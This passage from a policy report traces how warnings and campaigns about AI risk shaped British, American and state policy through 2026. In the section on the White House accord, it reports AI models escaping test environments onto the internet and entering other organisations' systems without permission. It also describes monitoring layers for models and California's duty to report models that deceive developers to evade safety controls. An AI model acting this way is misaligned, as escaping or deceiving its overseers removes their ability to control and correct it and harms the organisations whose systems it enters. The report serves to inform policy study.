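If private access caused the change, it should have followed the meetings and come first where the warners had access, but the British and American governments both announced funding before the meetings. The British government announced its £100 million a month before Sunak met the chief executives. The White House announced $140 million for new AI research institutes on 4 May, before Harris's meeting, so officials must have arranged it earlier. Previous conversations could have contributed to either sum, but nobody has documented one that did.

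The statement on Sunak's private meeting used the words "existential threats", and two weeks later he announced the summit. This is the best evidence in the sequence that private access affected policy, but it is weaker than it looks. Newspapers had been covering the pause letter and Hinton's departure for weeks by then, and Sunak would very likely have raised the subject with the three people he met whatever they had planned to say.

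Experts also had access to government for years before 2023 without much result. Hassabis had advised the Office for AI since 2018. If a trusted expert with access to ministers were enough to change policy, the change should have come much earlier.

### The case for the open letters

The pause letter failed in its main request. No laboratory stopped training, and no government imposed a moratorium. The white paper published a week later made no concessions to the letter, although by then it was too late for officials to rewrite the paper.

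The extinction statement came out six days after the wording of 24 May, so it cannot explain that wording. Sunak did respond to the statement in public, saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully, and this response counts as level 1 on the scale of effects. He announced the summit about a week later. A government can hardly plan an international summit and sound out the US government in a week, so the statement more likely helped Sunak justify the decision than caused him to make it.

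The pause letter is a more likely cause of the change of tone, because it came first and journalists asked ministers about it for weeks. But Hinton's departure and the White House meeting fell in the same eight weeks, so we cannot use the dates to separate their effects.

Private and public warnings were closely linked. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei met Sunak on 24 May, and all three signed the extinction statement published on 30 May, which repeated what they had told him in private. Signing it would have made their private warning more credible, and the statement mattered more because its signatories included people who could meet a prime minister.

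The product best explains why governments acted in 2023 and not in 2018, but it doesn't explain well why they discussed extinction. The letters, Hinton or the meetings could have prompted that, and there is no good way to tell which did without a draft, a diary or a more candid account from someone in Downing Street.

### What the warnings before 2020 contributed

The early warners had fewer proposals ready when the policy window opened than Kingdon's account of such windows would predict. The Lords committee had called in 2018 for a world summit in London, but it wanted one on ethical principles, and nothing in Clifford's evidence connects that request to the 2023 summit. The standing commission that the Commons committee proposed in 2016 only loosely resembled the taskforce. Britain's main tool was testing models before their release, which Clifford traced to OpenAI's own work on GPT-4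 in 2022. He called OpenAI's testing responsible, but said that private companies lack the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst cyber and biological threats, and that companies with rivals will be under pressure to cut testing short.

The warnings had been much more successful at producing specialists in the dangers of advanced AI. Bengio had signed the open letter of 2015, and in 2023 he agreed to chair the international scientific report that the summit commissioned. Amodei had presented *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* at the White House workshop of 2016. Paul Christiano, who had argued that a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely but took the danger seriously, joined the taskforce's advisory board. When ministers suddenly wanted such specialists, most of the candidates had entered the field through the earlier arguments about AI risk.

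The warnings visibly affected Britain's £100 million AI taskforce. The government committed the money before it took up the concern about AI risk, and people who had that concern then steered how it was used. In April 2023 the government presented the taskforce largely as a way to help Britain build and use AI. The May statement still gave it the job of improving public services alongside its work on safety. In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth to chair it. Hogarth, an investor, had written in the Financial Times that spring about a dangerous race towards "God-like AI". The government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November turned it into the AI Safety Institute, with loss of control among the subjects it would study.

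Britain might well have held an AI summit in 2023 even without the early warnings, since the prime minister wanted a leading role in a fashionable technology. But the summit would probably have spent more time on jobs, disinformation and competition. Later summits under other hosts moved towards those topics, though the politics had also changed by then.

### What the summit produced

Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, told the committee that the summit's biggest achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda. He said that in the summer his team would probably have settled for that as the main outcome.

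The summit also had more concrete results. The 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They agreed to Bengio's report, loosely modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel, and to two more summits. Nine companies promised a smaller group of governments that they would allow tests of their next models before release. China took no part in that promise, but Clifford denied that there had been a dispute. He said that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets and that the tests required trust on security matters.

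The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control", so the early warning reached level 2 in 28 countries at once. The promise on testing was voluntary, and Politico reported the following April that several companies had still not given the British institute early access to their models.

Clifford's reasons for the summit also suggest that the warning about deliberate misuse was the one that had persuaded officials. He spoke first about powerful tools in the hands of people "who may wish us harm" and only then about the more catastrophic risks of putting social and economic processes under the control of AI. Officials already had departments for terrorism and hostile states, but none for AI systems that hide their plans.

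### The change of American policy

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The American equivalent, which also dates from 2023, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

By the New Delhi summit of February 2026, more governments were signing declarations on AI than in 2023, but the declarations committed them to less. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries signed the New Delhi declaration without making a concrete commitment. MeriTalk contrasted the focus on safety at Bletchley Park with the new declaration's support for "industry-led voluntary measures". Common Dreams quoted Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios,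 as saying at the summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI".

The shift also happened outside the United States. Brookings described an international session on AI in 2026 that followed six months of consultation and more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups that took part ranked safety first, but only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and use AI themselves.

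### How a phone call stopped Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration came back to AI risk because of another model, Mythos, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026. Mythos was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted its release. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led much of the response, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Officials spent weeks negotiating an order that would invite companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support.

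Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but the White House cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reconstructs the reason from press reports. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president that morning without telling the officials in charge. Kahn wrote that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that a voluntary review would work like a licence in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory.

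That same week, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed an open letter urging him to make testing and approval compulsory before companies released powerful models. The callers had privately asked him to drop even voluntary testing, and within hours he did. The effect of the calls is unusually clear, although the callers had the easier task, because they were asking him not to act and he already disliked regulation. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted", which suggests that its association with the old warning about AI counted against it.

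If the reports are right, Musk also reversed his position. He says he asked Obama for regulation, but later, when he owned an AI company, he wanted the president to stop a voluntary scheme. The president stopped it for 12 days.

### What the order contains

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. In a story that day, which Fortune ran as *Trump killed his own AI order* (2026), the Associated Press could not tell how much it differed from the first. The callers had won a weaker text as well as a delay. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* identified the main change as a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, after industry objected that the longer wait would slow releases.

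The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process, which works in this order:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) assesses how well models can carry out cyberattacks, using tests that stay secret, and its director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
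- If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which is before public release, although news reports described it as ending at public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does, so the cut from 90 days may be smaller than it appears.

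Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that the draft had contained the same disclaimer, so Sacks had objected to a licensing scheme that it expressly excluded. His worry about a later president was harder to answer, since no order can bind the next president. Supporters of the review admitted that it also had drawbacks. A company that took part could release its models later than one that did not, and the testers might be unable to keep up, because companies had recently released six models in three months.

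The order's binding instructions apply to federal agencies, which must improve their own defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined, provided no new money and would leave gaps if a large developer declined to take part. The report also described a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security against attack. The order does not deal with a model that escapes its makers' control. It therefore rates level 3 for AI policy as a whole and level 0 for the early warning.

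Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) called the order a "small but meaningful shift", because the White House now accepted that government had some role to play. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says in its title that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "Still Rule the Roost". The order seems to have moved policy towards government involvement, as the German Marshall Fund says, but too little to displace the accelerationists, as CSIS says.

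The government could still act without a rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that officials who improvise in this way, case by case and through private channels, are more likely to overreach in a crisis than officials with a settled procedure.

No government is known to have noticed GPT-4 during its six months of testing, whereas in 2026 officials reacted to Mythos even though few people could use it. Part of the difference is that Anthropic had publicised the model's dangers, but governments now also employed people who could check such a claim. Kahn noted that the British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos. The ability to run such checks dates from the decisions of 2023 and may be their most useful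 lasting result.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The monitoring should cover whether a model behaves as its makers intend, and companies should ensure their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.

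Recent incidents prompted that last requirement. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These are small examples of the loss of control that people described to officials in 2015. If AI improves gradually, visible failures of this kind are to be expected.

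Trump called the White House AI safety accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated the matter as settled. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of future laws. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reported that Trump also told reporters he was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety.

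On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Bostrom's word for a future danger thus became the official name for software that agencies already use. Counting official documents that mention superintelligence would therefore now greatly overstate the influence of the early warnings.

### Burnham and Guterres in November 2026

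The British government has again received the warning in nearly its original form. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They told him there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quoted the letter and its evidence that companies were already using AI to build AI. OpenAI, for example, valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares.

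The next day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. He also told the committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

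The letter was dated only one day before the speech, so it is unlikely to have caused it. Burnham's staff and the institute probably prepared the two together. The letter still shows what had changed since 2015. Meyer and his co-authors found that credible insiders help a warning to persuade, and few governments employed such people in 2015. By 2026 the British prime minister could hear the warning from his own officials, who had tested the models and had no product to sell, though an institute that studies a danger has an interest in that danger being considered important.

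The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a similar appeal on 23 November, a week before Burnham. He called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He had spoken of deafening alarm about AI in June 2023. A secretary-general can raise a subject with governments but cannot make them adopt rules, and the American position in New Delhi leaves little room for the oversight he wants.

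### Attention and binding rules

| Government action | Level for AI policy as a whole | Level for the warning about losing control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce and institute, 2023 | 3 | 3 | At work under its new name |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 2 | 2 | Not binding |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | 3 | 0 | In force, voluntary for developers |
| White House accord, 2026 | 2 | 2 | Voluntary |
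| Burnham's call for a compact, 2026 | 2 | 2 | A proposal for 2027 |

The British institute has lasted best. It has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, perhaps because it gives ministers expertise and places little burden on companies.

None of the actions in the table places a legal duty on the companies that build frontier models, though such duties exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with stricter requirements above a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, and a few American states have passed laws too. In Britain, a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament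 passes a bill, the institute that wrote to him can test a company's model before release only if the company agrees.

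## What public campaigns on AI have changed

Organised public campaigning on AI began in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book on superintelligence, with a demand to ban autonomous weapons. Later campaigns have asked governments to stop or slow the development of the most powerful models. Campaigners usually say exactly which rule they want, so their success is easier to judge than that of someone who gave a president a general warning. But many campaigners also meet ministers and help to write bills, so their results depend partly on access to officials.

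| Campaign | Aim | Level for AI policy as a whole | Level for the warning about losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, from 2013 | A treaty banning autonomous weapons | 3, for a UN group that can only hold talks | 0 |
| PauseAI, from 2023 | A pause in training the most powerful models | 0 | 0 |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | A ban on building superintelligence | 0 | 0 |
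| ControlAI's briefings, from 2024 | A binding British law | 2, for a bill from a backbencher | 2 |
| Groups behind American state laws, from 2024 | Safety duties for frontier developers | 4 | 4 |

### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted an international treaty and national laws to ban such weapons before anyone deployed them. Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London* describes how about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met on 22 April 2013. The next day they briefed journalists and parliamentarians, brought a talking robot to Parliament Square and delivered a letter to the government. Within days the campaign had its first official reply (level 1), when the Ministry of Defence told the press that it had no plans to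 replace skilled personnel with fully autonomous systems.

In November 2013, seven months after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, had also added pressure that spring by calling for national moratoriums. Still, the campaign got its subject onto an international agenda faster than any of the people who gave warnings in private.

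On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, Stuart Russell and the Australian researcher Toby Walsh released an open letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people had signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures in all. Musk's complaint against OpenAI probably confuses this letter with his own unpublished appeal for regulation, since the complaint gives the same number of signatures and a date exactly three months later.

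In August 2017 the heads of more than a hundred technology companies, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, wrote to the UN about the danger of autonomous weapons. BetaNews' *Elon Musk and other tech leaders form The Campaign* wrongly credited them with founding the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which had started four years earlier. In November the Future of Life Institute and Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to kill political opponents. It drew more than two million views online, and campaigners showed it to diplomats at the UN in Geneva that month.

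The letter and the film cannot explain the main institutional step, because governments had already decided in December 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons. An earlier letter, which Russell and Walsh released in 2015, could have contributed, but the talks had been going on for more than a year by then. According to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the 2015 letter encouraged advocacy organisations, which is a smaller and more plausible effect.

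In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. Under two of them, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for their use because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026, as the Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported.

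Governments missed that deadline. In November 2026 a conference of the 128 member countries ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. By the campaign's own count, 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

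The convention works by consensus, so a single country can stop a treaty no matter how many others want it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The countries that wanted a treaty softened their position in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

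In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines could not get a ban through the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. Friendly governments negotiated a ban outside the convention in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons face the same obstacle and could take the same route, though probably also without the major powers. In a 2018 poll by the research company Ipsos, 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons, which suggests that public opinion was not what prevented a ban.

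The campaign has affected official behaviour more than Musk's private warning did, since governments have spent 13 years discussing its subject. It has had almost no effect on the fear that AI could escape human control, because its members object to a machine deciding to kill even if it does exactly what its commander intended.

### Protests and petitions against superintelligence

PauseAI, which started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to pause the training of the most powerful models. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, by the organiser of its British branch, the branch's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when the year began, and he was running the group mostly alone. Over the next year it held two conferences, helped to organise what he calls the largest AI protest in the world, and gathered the signatures of 63 British politicians for an open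 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety reporting. No government has paused training in response, and the politicians signed as individuals, so the result is 0 on the scale.

The Statement on Superintelligence reached far more people. The Future of Life Institute released it on 22 October 2025 with over 800 well-known signatories (The Nation (Thailand), *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported doing it. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, it set no end date.

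*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories who agree on little else: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. One version of the *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A later page from the Future of Life Institute shows 134,015.

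That is a large number for a letter about AI but a small one for a worldwide petition. In Britain alone, Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. A worldwide total also gives individual legislators little reason to act, because it doesn't show how many signatories can vote for them. No government has adopted the ban. Several leaders did call for a slower pace at the UN in September 2026, and *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed this on the institute's behalf but asked for practical measures. Nobody has shown that the statement prompted those speeches, which came eleven months later, after much other alarming news about AI.

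A newer campaign, Team Human, tries to fix the problem of anonymous signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced it in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* as a movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Online video makers with a combined 300 million subscribers lead it. The form on Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the signatory's own representative. The campaign is only a few months old and has no results to report yet.

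### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British non-profit, has approached legislators one at a time since November 2024. One of its advisers described the first months in *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat*. By mid-May 2025 the adviser had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons, about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The adviser also had eight meetings with staff only.

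After a briefing, ControlAI asks the legislator to sign a public statement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful AI. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so the statement was easy for Labour members to sign.

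ControlAI claims on its website to have briefed over 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office, and to have more than 100 supporters. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that it passed 100 in December 2025. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings it got mostly by writing to people who did not know the organisation. Of these supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

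ControlAI's meetings with legislators count as private warnings in this report, while the signatures, press coverage and mass emails are public campaigning. ControlAI uses each to support the other. A legislator who sees colleagues' names on a public list is more likely to agree to a meeting, and the meeting adds another name. The 125 signatures therefore should not be credited to either method alone.

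On a rough comparison, ControlAI's meetings with legislators produced far more signatures per contact than emails did. The meetings produced about three signatures for every four held. The organisation's British subscribers sent legislators over 10,000 emails, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* attributes between 5 and 10 signatures directly to the emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent. This difference may overstate the advantage of meetings, because legislators who agree to meet strangers about superintelligence are already curious, whereas the emails also went to legislators who were not. Some emails may also have led to meetings. ControlAI could have measured the effect of meetings by choosing at random which legislators to approach first and comparing them with the rest.

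Legislators also risk very little by signing, and getting the government to act is harder. ControlAI gave Downing Street a full draft bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced its Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in Parliament. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* pointed out that such bills from individual members very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, has led the effort in the Lords to have AI formally recognised as a threat to national security.

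The campaign may have influenced Burnham's November 2026 appeal, since the prime minister's office had heard ControlAI's case. But his own AI Security Institute was making the same argument with better evidence, and he did not promise the British law that ControlAI wanted.

### How California got a law on its second attempt

American states have gone further than the British government by passing laws on frontier AI. These laws are the closest thing to a binding result that campaigners can claim.

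| Bill | Outcome | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, liability for severe harm |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
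| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means it proposed the idea and helped write the text. The sponsors of SB 1047 included Encode, an organisation founded by students, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement. These groups campaigned in public, but they also had access to the person drafting the bill, which few of the people who gave early warnings had.

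California's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in Biden's executive order. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and so did Musk, although he owned an AI company by then. The legislature passed it by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that could be just as dangerous.

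Supporters and opponents of the bill both claimed public support. A poll for the Center for AI Safety's political arm found that 77% of Californians supported making companies test models for safety risks before release. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll and found 28% in favour. The wording of the first poll presented a precaution that sounded sensible and left out its cost, while the wording of the second described the bill largely as its opponents saw it. Few respondents can have known about the bill before the pollster described it, so the description probably had a large effect on their answers.

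After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener wrote these ideas into SB 53. The new bill had no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audits and no special liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it, and the other large companies resisted it less than SB 1047. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

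The two bills had the same author, several of the same sponsors and the same governor, and the public was worried about AI in both years. The biggest difference was in their content, which also changed how strongly companies opposed them. If public support had been decisive, Newsom would probably have signed the first bill. Public support seems to have let politicians vote for a safety law without fear of losing their seats, but it did not force them to choose a strict one.

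The public may deserve more credit. A second veto would have looked bad for a governor who had promised to return to the subject. National politics had also shifted. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the technology industry supported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it after protests from state officials, child safety groups and many Republicans. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* reprints her remark without naming her. Most opponents of the ban were defending states' rights or children's safety, but their victory kept SB 53 possible.

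### New York and Illinois

New York's law followed a similar path. Alex Bores, a state assembly member trained in computer science, and state senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The signed law lowered that maximum to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue.

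Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had given up an audit requirement when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 less than two years earlier. The Illinois law fits Kingdon's idea of softening, and on that view SB 1047 had more influence than its veto suggests.

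The state laws count as level 4 for the warning about losing control as well as for AI policy in general. Under SB 53, a model that evades the control of its developer or user is one of the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this makes a catastrophe more likely. Companies therefore now have a legal duty in California to report Bostrom's treacherous turn. The duty is narrow, though, because each company writes its own framework and the state does not decide what level of safety is sufficient.

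Campaigners can fairly claim that SB 53 would not have existed without them, or at least not in 2025, because they helped write the bill that led to it. They secured it largely by working directly with a sympathetic legislator and having a text ready. Companies also worked directly with lawmakers, and appear to have had more say than campaigners over what was taken out.

### What voters told pollsters in 2026

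Most Americans are now uneasy about how fast AI is developing. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

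About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. This comparison is more informative than the first figure alone, because hardly anyone would call human control unimportant. The government has tended to put innovation and competition with China ahead of human control.

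In another September poll, by Quinnipiac University, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reported in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). The question itself suggests the threat to respondents, and "somewhat concerned" can describe a passing thought. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published by allies of the Future of Life Institute, cites a result that suits campaigners even better. In a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited, at least for now. The survey appeared as part of a campaign for strict rules and deserves the same caution as the polls on SB 1047.

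None of these questions shows whether anyone would change their vote. Public worry moves politicians when one party expects to gain from it, and neither party seems well placed to do so. Labow reported that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could do a good job. Data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but voters can object to a nearby data centre without having any view on superintelligence.

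### Whether legislators follow public concern about AI

The political scientist Daniel Schiff tested whether the public influences what Congress says about AI in *Framing Contestation and Public Influence on Policymakers* (2024). He collected about five million messages on AI that the public had posted on Twitter, and the messages on AI from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021. He used text analysis to sort them by whether they discussed AI in terms of the economy, rivalry between countries or ethics. Then he examined the timing. If the public influences Congress, a rise in public messages should help to predict a later rise in messages from politicians, even after accounting for what the politicians had already been posting.

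He found that when the public talked more about AI, members of Congress talked more about it afterwards. But when he looked at each subject separately, Congress followed the public only on the economy. A surge of public concern about the ethics of AI, the category closest to the warnings about safety, had no comparable effect on what politicians said.

This would help explain why campaigners have found it easier to get attention than the rule they want. It also suggests that Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who told Ortutay and Sanders he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, may be a more persuasive constituent than someone who writes to Congress about extinction.

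The study relies on Twitter messages. People who post about AI there are not typical voters, and a politician's message is weak evidence of how they will vote. The public may also appear to lead legislators when both are following the news. If a newspaper published an alarming story on Monday, the public might post about it that evening and a senator's staff on Wednesday, and the public would appear to have led the senator. The messages all date from before ChatGPT, when few voters had used a chatbot and Congress had no serious bill on frontier AI to vote on. The finding that ethical concern went unheeded may not hold for legislators who have since heard the same concern from the heads of AI companies.

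## Private warnings about pandemics and what they achieved

American presidents have also received early warnings about pandemics and germ weapons, and two of them responded with large sums of money soon after reading frightening books. Bill Clinton's government began stockpiling medicines for civilians in 1998, and George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion in 2005. These cases are easier to judge than the AI warnings, because budgets record what the government did and COVID-19 later showed how well the preparations worked.

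### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In late December 1997, at a private gathering in South Carolina, Clinton asked the geneticist Craig Venter whether terrorists could make existing viruses deadlier. Venter said they could, and recommended *The Cobra Event*, a new novel by Richard Preston in which a scientist infects New York with an engineered virus. Clinton read it and asked officials and members of Congress what they thought. *Terrorists and biological weapons* (Wright, 2006) gives the fullest account of what followed, based on memoirs, government documents and interviews with nine participants.

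People who wanted more spending on biodefence had helped Preston with the novel. Richard Danzig, whose views on technological superiority later influenced the donor behind CSET, had helped him gain access to people in government and offered literary suggestions. Frank Young, a former head of emergency preparedness at the Public Health Service, had also advised him.

Richard Clarke, who handled counterterrorism at the White House, wanted more money for biodefence but doubted that most departments took the subject seriously. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told him to frighten the Cabinet first. In March 1998 Clarke put about forty senior officials through a secret exercise in which an invented virus spread across California and the Southwest. The officials had little idea how the government would identify the virus or whether it should impose a quarantine, and nobody discussed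 whether terrorists could make such a virus.

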